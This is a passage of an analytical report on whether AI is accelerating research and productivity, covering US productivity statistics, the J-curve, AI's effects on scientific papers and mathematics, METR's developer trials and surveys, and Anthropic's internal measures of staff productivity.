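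gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that public information already explains most of the change. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and then used computing power that it hadn't been able to use before in a few larger training runs over the next five or six months.

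The break in the fitted line falls within about a month of Spud, which fits this explanation well. gw doesn't insist that the explanation is true, but treats it as the default unless AI-driven research can be shown to explain the break better, and thinks Cotra, Denain and Cunningham should have included it. AI may still have helped with the later runs, but the published losses can't show how much, because they would look the same whether people or AI had found the improvements.

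### Data that could separate the explanations

The explanations lead to different predictions for 2027, so a longer record would help tell them apart. The table lists what each explanation implies and what a company would have to publish for outsiders to test it.

| Explanation | What should happen next | Most useful data |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistance | The pace rises further as AI takes over more research | The rate of algorithmic progress by month, alongside the share of research that AI leads |
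| More research computing | The pace follows the growth of experiments and slows if that growth slows | Computing power for experiments, separate from training and customers |
| Late reinforcement learning at Anthropic | The pace stays near its new level, then falls as the method reaches its limits | Computing power used for reinforcement learning, and the gain from each increase |
| A jump at Mythos | The pace returns towards its old level | Scores of several later models from separate pretraining runs |
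| A backlog at OpenAI | Log-perplexity falls more slowly once the backlog is used up | Log-perplexity of new models, with the computing power used for each |

No single row would settle the question, since several causes can operate together. For example, rising AI assistance and harder-to-find ideas could cancel each other out and leave a straight line that looks like the result of a single break. Estimates of algorithmic progress would be especially useful because they remove the effect of larger training runs. METR has seen such estimates for Anthropic but can't publish them.

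An experiment would test more directly whether AI is causing faster AI research. A company could give two similar research teams the same computing power, let only one use the newest models, and compare what they discover over several months. That would be expensive, and a company racing its competitors has little reason to slow down one of its teams.

Anthropic has proposed reporting how it divides its computing power and what share of research AI leads, and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures. METR had intended to examine the split of computing power between improving capabilities and safety work during its eleven weeks, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

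## Has the pace changed in productivity and scientific output?

American workers' output per hour has grown faster since 2019 than in the decade before, but there is little sign that technology as a whole is advancing faster. The part of growth that economists credit to technology has picked up only slightly, and by one measure it was close to zero in the year to early 2026. Scientists who use AI publish more papers, though it isn't clear that they discover more. The clearest change is in mathematics, where AI solved several famous problems in 2026.

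### How economists measure technology

Nobody can count technology directly. Economists instead work out how much of the growth in output comes from using more labour and more capital (equipment, buildings, software and the like), and treat what is left over as a sign of better technology. This remainder is the growth of total factor productivity, or TFP:

TFP growth = output growth − (a × capital growth + (1 − a) × labour growth)

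Here a is capital's share of total costs, so the input that businesses spend more on gets more weight.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), in *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), gives the figures for American private business outside farming in 2025. Output grew 2.6%, capital 2.7% and labour 1.1%. A capital share of about 0.375 fits these numbers, so the two inputs together grew by 0.375 × 2.7 + 0.625 × 1.1, or 1.7%. That leaves 0.9% for TFP. (The published figure is 0.8% because BLS works with unrounded numbers.)

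A bakery that adds a second identical oven and crew should bake twice as much bread. If it bakes more than that, something other than ovens and bakers must have improved, such as the recipe or how the crew plans its day.

TFP can rise without an invention. BLS notes that it also reflects economies of scale and the movement of resources between businesses. If customers leave a badly run bakery for a well-run one, TFP rises although nobody has learned anything new. TFP can also miss real improvements. When someone uses the free version of ChatGPT to plan a holiday, the time saved doesn't count as business output.

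Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is easier to measure and gets most of the news coverage. It rises with TFP, but also when workers get more equipment or the workforce becomes more skilled. Of the 2.2% rise in 2025, TFP contributed 0.8 points, extra capital per hour 0.9 and changes in the workforce 0.4.

| Period | Labour productivity, growth per year | TFP, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
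| 1990–2000 | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 2019–2025 | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 2.2% | 0.8% |

Both measures have grown faster since 2019 than in the twelve years before, but more slowly than in the early 2000s. Growth in both slowed in 2025, while use of generative AI kept rising.

### The latest figures and their revisions

Labour productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest in six years, according to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It rose 2.4% over the year to that quarter. Since the end of 2019 it has grown 2.3% a year, well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the 2.2% average since 1947. This counts as an acceleration only if the slower growth of the 2010s is taken as normal.

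Growth in a single quarter is very weak evidence of a change in pace. Two quarters before the 4.9% rise, growth was only 0.3%, by BLS's June estimate. BLS also revises its estimates heavily. It raised its figure for the third quarter of 2026 from 3.6% to 4.9%. Ferreira (2026), in *US Labor Productivity Growth Slows to 1.8% in Q4 2025*, reported a cut from 2.8% to 1.8% for the last quarter of 2025, and Quartz (2026) reported one from 0.8% to 0.3% for the following quarter. These revisions, of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points, are about as large as the speed-up that people are trying to explain. But quarterly figures show what growth would be if it continued at the same rate for a year, so a revision of 1.3 points changes the actual level of productivity by only about 0.3%.

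Other revisions persist. In early 2026, BLS raised its estimate of labor productivity growth for the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2% a year, partly because it had cut its estimate of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 without changing its estimate of output for the same period. BLS also raised its estimate of total factor productivity growth for 2024 by 0.2 percentage points in *Revised total factor productivity 2024* (2025).

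Even with perfect data, random variation in yearly growth could hide a change in pace. If yearly growth varies randomly around its average with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, a four-year average has a standard error of 0.6 points, so a real speed-up of one point would be hard to distinguish from chance.

### Does AI explain the rise?

The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks AI's effect on productivity is already visible. Fortune (2026) described his argument in February, after BLS cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. He argued that each worker must have produced more, because the economy had kept growing. He put productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7%, nearly double the average of the past decade. The Decoder objected that spending on data centres may account for the growth in output, and noted that he had co-founded an AI consulting firm.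 Official figures later put productivity growth for the year at just over 2%.

In March the economist Alex Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the revised data showed signs of gains from AI, and that Jason Furman, a former White House economic adviser, now agreed. But Furman doesn't think the effect is large. In July he told the Chinese business outlet Yicai, in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026), that AI had perhaps added half a percentage point in total since 2019. Even if all of that came after ChatGPT's release, it would average less than 0.2 points a year.

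The timing of the productivity pickup is some evidence against a large effect from generative AI so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve Board staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that the pickup mostly began before generative AI spread. They find only small effects so far but expect large and lasting ones in future.

There are also other explanations for the faster productivity growth. According to International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026), which relays research from the San Francisco Fed, output per hour has grown 2.5% a year since early 2023, up from 1.5% between 2005 and 2022. More capital and more intensive use of existing workers and equipment contributed 1.3 points a year, nearly double their earlier contribution. This increase accounts for roughly 0.6 points of the one-point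 rise, though some of the new capital is AI equipment. The bank's Huiyu Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, leaves open whether the gains are a lasting benefit of investment in AI or a temporary boost.

Ordinary TFP can rise without better technology when existing equipment is used harder. For example, a factory that runs its machines for two shifts instead of one makes more with the same machines. As The Overshoot explains, economists at the San Francisco Fed try to remove this effect, and call the result utilisation-adjusted TFP. It rose 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity rose about 2.5%, according to the think tank CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*.

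CSIS thinks productivity has risen mostly because many companies kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021, expecting demand to return, and have since increased output without hiring much. Consistent with this, the industries that held on to the most workers later cut hours the most. CSIS also tested six measures of each industry's exposure to AI, including one built from about two million conversations with Claude. None predicted which industries cut hours or which had faster productivity growth.

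This is good evidence against a large AI effect up to 2024, when the detailed industry data end, but it offers little insight into the coding agents that became popular in late 2025. CSIS also contrasts the present with the 1990s boom, when output sped up and hours grew, and describes hours today as falling. By BLS's figures, hours have been roughly flat, falling 0.1% in 2024 and rising 0.4% in 2025. Immigration policy may be part of the reason. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article republished by The Nightly, notes that tighter rules removed many workers from farming and construction. Output per hour is relatively low in those industries, so the national average rises when those workers leave.

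The best industry-level evidence for an AI effect comes from the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker there rose 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, against 2.2% for the whole economy. But output per worker has long grown faster in this sector, averaging 7.7% a year since 2010 against 1.2% for the whole economy, so both recently grew at about 1.8 times their usual rates. Data centres also need a lot of equipment and few staff, which raises output per worker even if the technology stays the same.

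Alberto Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, described a more formal test, which assumes that the economy switches between long periods of high and low productivity growth and estimates which kind it is in now. *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* (Musalem, 2026) gave a 25% probability that the United States was in a high-growth period in the first quarter of 2026. The strong third quarter would presumably raise that figure.

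### Solow's paradox and the J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, an observation that became known as Solow's paradox. Growth in output per hour eventually picked up, averaging 3.3% a year from 1996 to 2004. Abdelrahman and Foerster (2026), in *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, find no strong evidence of a similar shift today, but note that the signals were also mixed in the early 1990s, just before that boom.

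Electricity took even longer. A timeline from the San Francisco Fed (2026) puts commercial electric lighting in 1879 and the transformation of factories in the 1920s. Factory owners first replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and could rearrange the building around the flow of work.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models this kind of delay. A company that adopts a major new technology also has to retrain staff, redesign its processes and reorganise its data. This work is an investment, but much of it never appears in the statistics as one. Measured productivity can therefore dip before it rises, tracing a J shape.

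Suppose a firm has 100 workers, and each makes one unit a year. It then has five of them spend two years rebuilding its processes around AI. When they return, everyone is 12% more productive.

| Year | Workers making goods | Measured output | Unmeasured investment | Measured output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 95 | 95 | 5 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 95 | 95 | 5 | 0.95 |
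| 3 | 100 | 112 | 0 | 1.12 |

The statistics show a 5% fall in productivity in the first year, although the firm was as productive as before. Its workers were improving its processes, which the statistics don't count as output. The 18% jump in the third year overstates the gain, because part of it comes from workers going back to making goods and because the statistics leave the improved processes, a form of capital, out of the firm's inputs.

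Furman sees this pattern in American companies. He thinks that some have become less productive for now because they employ many people to work out how to use AI, that most have hardly started, and that perhaps a tenth already get large gains.

A low productivity figure today fits both a J-curve and a technology that doesn't do much. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote that there may be a J-curve for AI, or "maybe not". Knowing the size of the hidden investment would help to show which explanation is right. If businesses went from spending nothing on it to spending 1% of national output (around $300 billion a year in the United States), measured growth would be about one percentage point too low in the year of the increase. If the spending then stayed at 1%, it would hide no further growth, so hidden investment can explain several slow years in a row only if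 it keeps rising as a share of output.

### One-off gains and lasting growth

The time that AI saves can also raise the level of productivity without permanently raising its growth rate. In late 2024, American workers reported savings equal to 1.4% of all work hours. If they used all that time to do more work, output per hour would rise by 1/(1 − 0.014) − 1, or about 1.4%. Spread over two years, this would add 0.7 percentage points a year to growth. If productivity would otherwise have grown 1.5% a year, it would grow 2.2% a year for two years and then return to 1.5%, even if workers kept saving the same amount of time with AI.

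Growth stays higher only if the time savings keep increasing. So far they have, reaching 2.2% of hours in the second quarter of 2026, a gain of about half a point a year. That could explain a good part of the recent pickup if workers' guesses are right, but Furman's estimate of AI's total contribution is less than a quarter as large.

The Economist's article breaks AI's effect on output into how many people use it, how much they use it, and how much it helps with each task. If 40% of workers use it for 15% of their hours and get 25% more done in those hours, total output rises by 0.40 × 0.15 × 0.25, or 1.5%. Doubling the hours of use would add a one-time gain of another 1.5%. Neither the share of workers nor the share of hours can exceed 100%, so in the long run AI can keep raising output only if the gain per task keeps growing.

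AI could raise growth for much longer if it helps people invent things, because each year's inventions add to those of the year before. Kevin Warsh, chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in November that AI could "supercharge idea generation" and keep growth well above its long-run average (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*).

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

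Before generative AI, research seemed to be getting less productive. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* with a simple equation:

growth rate of a technology = research productivity × research effort

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measured research effort by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, which gives roughly the number of researchers the money could hire. Its best-known case is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level. The paper also found declines in crop breeding and medicine.

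"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" used growth in total factor productivity to measure research output for the American economy as a whole. Since the 1930s, research effort had risen 23-fold, while research productivity, the growth produced per unit of effort, had fallen 41-fold, halving about every 13 years. On that trend, the country must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

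This result depends on measuring progress in percentages. A technology that improves by the same amount every year grows by a smaller percentage each year, so a research team can seem less productive while achieving as much as before. Philippon (2022) argued in *Additive Growth* that TFP grows by roughly constant amounts. If he is right, much of the decline comes from measuring in percentages.

When progress is measured in percentage terms, an AI tool that made every researcher 50% more productive would offset less than eight years of the decline in research productivity. After that, the decline would resume unless the tools kept improving.

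### More papers, but better ones?

Researchers who use AI write more scientific papers. In *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied more than two million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. The researchers used a program to look for signs of AI-written text in the abstracts, then compared authors' output before and after they seemed to start using AI. Output rose by about a third on the server for physics, mathematics and computer science, and by more than half on those for biology and social science. The largest gains were among authors who were probably not native English speakers.

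That last finding suggests that AI mostly removed an obstacle to writing. This is valuable to the people concerned, but it doesn't mean that they made a third more discoveries. The quality of the papers is also harder to judge. Complex writing went with a better chance of publication in a journal or at a conference among papers without signs of AI, but with a worse chance among papers with them. So polished prose has become a poor guide to whether the science is good, and reviewers have more of it to read.

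In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million natural science papers going back to 1980, so their findings include AI tools that predate generative AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research as a whole covered a range of topics about 5% narrower. This is probably because AI works best where there is already plenty of data, which draws scientists to established questions.

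AI alone doesn't explain the threefold difference, because ambitious scientists with large teams probably adopt new tools sooner and would have published more anyway. Most of those papers used machine learning to analyse data, long before chatbots existed. More encouragingly, Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers who used language models cited more varied sources, including more books and recent work. Both findings can be true, because someone can read more widely and still work on a popular topic.

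Studies that count discoveries directly are rare. A widely quoted one, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), reported that AI helped scientists at a large company discover 44% more materials. In May 2025, MIT, where the author had been a doctoral student, announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data.

### How could anyone count the change in mathematics?

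The change in mathematics is plain without statistics. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question open since the late 1970s and an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Carollo and colleagues cite another case, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, as a sign that AI is speeding up research. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, of which mathematicians had solved only one in the twenty-five years to 2025.

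A fair measure of pace would start from a list of problems that already existed, such as the Millennium problems or the hundreds of questions that Erdős left behind, and record what share of the open ones is solved each year. A list of famous successes doesn't measure pace, because anyone can choose it afterwards. If 100 problems are open and mathematicians solve two, the rate is 2%. If they solve 20 of the remaining 98 the next year, it is just over 20%. Dividing by the number still open keeps the rate from falling just because the list gets shorter. The remaining problems tend to be the hardest, so even a steady rate would be a sign of progress.

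Problems also overlap and differ in importance. The local smoothing conjecture implies two other central conjectures, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, so its proof could count as one result or three. The number of years a problem stood open doesn't reliably measure its importance, since some problems stay open for decades because few people try them. Weighting by years would give Erdős's conjecture 80 points and local smoothing 35, though local smoothing may well matter more to other mathematicians.

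Another way to measure mathematical output is to count computer-checked proofs. The proofs of local smoothing and VP ≠ VNP both have versions in Lean, a language in which a program can verify every step. OpenAI's models produced the Lean version of the local smoothing proof within a day of finding the proof. Counting new theorems in Lean would be quick and reliable, but the total would also rise whenever someone translated an old theorem, and trivial results would count as much as great ones. Citations could show which results other mathematicians build on, but they take years to accumulate.

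None of this would appear in TFP for a long time, if ever, since a theorem has no price. Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as results divided by effort, so it can fall even when problems are being solved faster. If mathematicians and AI solved ten times as many problems with a hundred times the resources, research productivity would fall by 90%. To calculate it, economists would need to know how much computing power AI companies used on these proofs, including failed attempts.

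## How well do people judge how much AI speeds up their own work?

People misjudged how much AI sped up their work in the only proper test so far. In a trial in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had cut their working time by a fifth, but AI had lengthened it by about a fifth. AI tools are much better now and probably speed up most programmers, but nobody knows how far to trust programmers' own estimates. This matters because much of the evidence on AI's effects comes from asking people, including the estimate that AI saves 2.2% of working hours in the United States.

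### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to) and paid them $150 an hour. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it had over a million lines of code.

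Each developer listed jobs that the project needed, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw with even odds then decided whether they could use AI for that job. Because they had defined the jobs beforehand, they couldn't save the easy ones for AI. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool they liked or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The 246 completed jobs, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, took about two hours each.

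The table shows what people expected and what happened, for a job that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| Estimate | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the jobs | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain. But even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% time saving the developers thought they had made.

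The developers could usually tell a long job from a short one. Their forecasts for individual jobs correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI allowed and 0.59 without). But they misjudged how much difference AI made, and their view hardly changed after they had used it for the whole trial.

Becker and colleagues also labelled screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing instructions for the AI, waiting for it, checking its work and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which might help explain why they felt faster even though they were working more slowly.

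These results cover early-2025 tools in a setting where AI had little room to help. The developers knew their projects extremely well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues thought AI could still give large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better models might soon speed up even these developers.

### Why METR had to change the experiment

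METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reports that those ten took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The results cover more than 800 tasks, but both intervals include zero.

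METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a trial that would bar them from using it on half their tasks, and these were probably the people who expected the most from AI. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

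If developers leave a few tasks out of a trial, the trial can miss most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts eight of them to 9.5 hours each and the other two to one hour each, which reduces the total from 100 hours to 78, a saving of 22%. If the developer leaves out the last two, the trial measures a saving of only 5%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier for developers to decline to take part. AI agents made it hard to record the time spent on each task, because a developer could set an agent to work on one task and switch to another while waiting.

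*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers and estimates a speed-up of about 20%. It deliberately uses assumptions that favour a high figure, so 20% is not a best guess. Tasks that developers never submitted could have shown far larger gains.

METR is considering several other designs. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay, or give everyone the same fixed tasks so nobody can withhold any. It could also have each developer use AI for all tasks or none, which would stop people from choosing tasks to suit the random assignment. But even more developers might refuse to take part in that design, and it would be worse at detecting small effects.

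### Speed and value in METR's survey

Surveys are much cheaper than trials and don't require anyone to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent said AI made their tasks three times as fast. Three other questions asked how much more value they produced with AI, meaning work that they, their team or their managers would find valuable. The median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times as much.

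Speed and value differ mainly because people change what they work on when AI makes some tasks faster. Suppose a researcher used to work 40 hours a week and produce one point of value an hour. With AI, she spends 30 hours on the same sort of work at the old speed and the other ten building ten dashboards. Each dashboard would have taken her nine hours by hand but is worth two points. Her week's work would have taken 120 hours without AI instead of 40, so she can truthfully report that she is three times as fast. But she has produced 50 points of value instead of 40, a gain of only 25%.

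AI can also increase the value of someone's work more than its speed, if it lets them do important work they couldn't have done before. METR still expects the speedup to be larger than the gain in value in most cases, and suspects that people often think about speed even when survey questions are about productivity in general.

The pace of research is a separate measure, because it also depends on computing power and other inputs. Greenblatt's proposed formula for software progress gives researchers' labour an exponent of 0.55. If every researcher's work became 1.25 times as valuable and computing power for experiments stayed on its old trend, progress would be about 1.13 times as fast (1.25^0.55). The same change in how people work could therefore be reported as a threefold, 1.25-fold or 1.13-fold gain, depending on the question.

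The median respondent to METR's survey thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. So they remembered a rise of about 54% over the past year but forecast only 25% for the next. March 2025 was in the middle of the first trial, when AI was slowing developers down. The two groups did different work, so both results could be right, but the survey respondents may well have shared some of the trial developers' optimism.

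There are other reasons to doubt the survey's results. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. The answers to one question about value should have been roughly the reciprocal of the answers to another, but they weren't. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They knew about the 2025 trial, which may have made their estimates more realistic or led them to overcorrect. AI may also help less with their work.

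METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see the published work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. In another case, agents seemed to be doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or quantity than in value. METR still doesn't rule out the survey's averages, which are far less extreme.

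### What Anthropic's staff reported

Anthropic has asked its own staff similar questions several times. In a 2025 survey, employees said they used Claude in 60% of their work and estimated that it made them 50% more productive. Todd gives the results for two models from early 2026, and Brinsa describes the polls from October.

| Survey | People asked | Self-reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 132 | 1.5-fold |
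| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Fewer than 20 | 2-fold (median), 2.5-fold (mean) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | About 130 | 4-fold (geometric mean) |
| Best internal model, October 2026 | Informal Slack polls | About 12-fold (average) |

These figures don't form a proper trend because the groups and methods changed. The type of average also affects the result. If four people answer 2, 2, 4 and 16, the median is 3, the geometric mean is 4 and the ordinary mean is 6. In the October polls, staff voted with emoji reactions, which probably didn't encourage much thought about what they would have achieved without AI.

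People outside the company were sceptical well before the figure reached twelve. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that employees who considered the question carefully would put the gain closer to 1.5-fold, where the gain means the effect of making researchers faster at everything they do. Todd cites Greenblatt's similar estimate of 1.6-fold and calculates that this would speed up overall progress only about 1.2-fold. Anthropic itself thought that even a fourfold gain for researchers would less than double the overall pace.

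The sceptics may have underestimated the gain from AI. METR found that the pace had doubled by October and attributed this mostly to AI. A 1.6-fold gain in labour is too small to explain that doubling, although the models had also improved since the spring. The true gain could still be far below twelvefold if Anthropic also expanded its experiments faster than before.

Anthropic has also used surveys directly in its safety decisions. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher, and so posed very little risk of automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

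METR objected to the survey's size and questions, and also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The survey covered 16 people, so each answer was 6% of the sample and a single mistake mattered. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based that judgment on its own tests and on the fact that nobody had reported the model automating research in a key field.

Such judgements can be unstable. In a later survey of 18 researchers for Mythos Preview, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level colleague, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. Todd notes that Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question further with the respondents.

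### Eight times as much code

Output can be counted without asking people for their opinion. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase as in 2021–2024. The figure was 2.5 times at the end of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026.

Kwa argues that an eightfold rise implies that coding agents have more than doubled what researchers get done. He starts with the same kind of economic model that Cotra uses, but applies it to the two parts of a researcher's own work, coding and everything else:

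uplift = M^β

Here M is the rise in code output and β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If M is 8, β is 0.5 and AI doesn't help with the rest of their work, the uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

This simple version assumes that researchers keep spending half their time on coding. They might instead spend less time on it because it is faster, or more because it is more productive. Kwa therefore tried a more general model in which σ measures how easily extra code can substitute for other work.

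| σ | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitute) | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (simple version) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 (good substitute) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift barely changes with how well code substitutes for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers shift their time away from coding, so they could produce eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast, which would free up many hours for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same amount. At an eightfold rise, the two effects happen to almost cancel out.

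The result is much more sensitive to β, the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding. Kwa uses 50% because that is roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable, so his alternative to self-report also depends partly on people's estimates. If the share was only a third, the uplift is exactly 2, and if it was smaller, the uplift is less than 2.

### Cheap code and useful code

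The argument also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which the 2025 trial gives reason to doubt. When developers were allowed to use AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had forecast a task would take, but they took longer to finish the tasks. Measuring their productivity in lines of code would have shown a gain despite the slowdown.

Kwa tries to correct for this problem using data from ten developers in that trial. He estimates that AI made code for comparable jobs 1.22 to 2.57 times as long, with a middle value of 1.83. Dividing by 1.83 cuts the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold. He also corrects for AI speeding up routine code more than important code, which on its own lowers the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. Both corrections together lower it to between 1.84 and 2.08.

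But he doubts that longer code explains most of the recent rise. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and newer models don't seem much wordier than their predecessors.

A harder problem is code that works but nobody much needed. Kwa has seen colleagues at METR redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check, which they would never have done by hand. People may also write more code because doing it with AI is fun. His model assumes that people divide their time to make the most research progress, so it overstates the value of work they do for other reasons.

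Together, modest versions of these problems are enough to undermine the claim. If AI makes code 1.5 times as long and, after adjusting for that, half of the remaining output is nearly worthless, the eightfold rise shrinks to about 2.7-fold. With β at 0.5, the uplift is then only 1.6. But AI probably also helps with reading, planning and writing. If it made researchers 1.3 times as productive at everything except coding, Kwa's basic estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. His best guess for coding agents alone is about 2.5.

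Kwa calculates, using Greenblatt's formula, that even an uplift of 2.8 would make research only about 1.8 times as fast, and that doubling its pace would take an uplift of about 3.5.

Newer data from Anthropic avoids one weakness of company-wide averages, which can change as people join or leave. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. The company also closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. Sales and contracts are closer than lines of code to the results a business cares about. But people may adopt a tool when they have a lot of work that suits it, so the tool may not explain all of the increase in their output.

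Wilmers and colleagues also found that human attention had become the bottleneck. By August 2026, AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their week to read everything their agents produced. Staff now spend some of their time building tools to keep track of the agents. If people no longer read most of the code, they have less reason to keep it short, so the amount of code will become an even worse measure of progress.

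### When to trust a self-report

The 2025 trial suggests that people are better at estimating how long a task takes than how much AI changed that time. So it's probably better to ask them how long particular tasks took with and without AI than to ask for one overall multiplier. But this works only if they have recently done similar work without AI, and many programmers haven't. Their reluctance to work without AI, which spoiled METR's second trial, also makes surveys harder to answer accurately.

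Changes in people's answers may be more reliable than the answers themselves. If everyone overstates their gain by a factor of 1.5, then reported gains of 2x and 3x are really 1.33x and 2x, but the 50% rise between them is correct. This holds only if the same people answer the same question and their optimism stays constant. METR hopes to repeat its survey with the same participants. It could then compare their forecast for March 2027 with what they report that month, although the two could match and both be wrong.

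METR recommends surveying managers and people who study productivity, since they may have a more realistic view of what employees deliver. A company that wants to know about research progress should ask about value and define that term carefully.

The most direct way to calibrate a survey is to run an experiment on the same people. The developers in the first trial thought they were 1.25 times as fast with AI but were actually 0.84 times as fast, so they overstated its effect by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing by the same factor would reduce the threefold speed-up in METR's survey to twofold and the twelvefold gain at Anthropic to eightfold. But the factor comes from 16 people using early-2025 tools, and there is little reason to think it still holds for people who direct teams of agents, so researchers would need to measure it again.

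METR's median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but nobody had to pay. To get firmer answers, METR would like to repeat the question with a real chance that respondents lose access. If access were removed at random, researchers could also compare what people with and without the tools produced that month.

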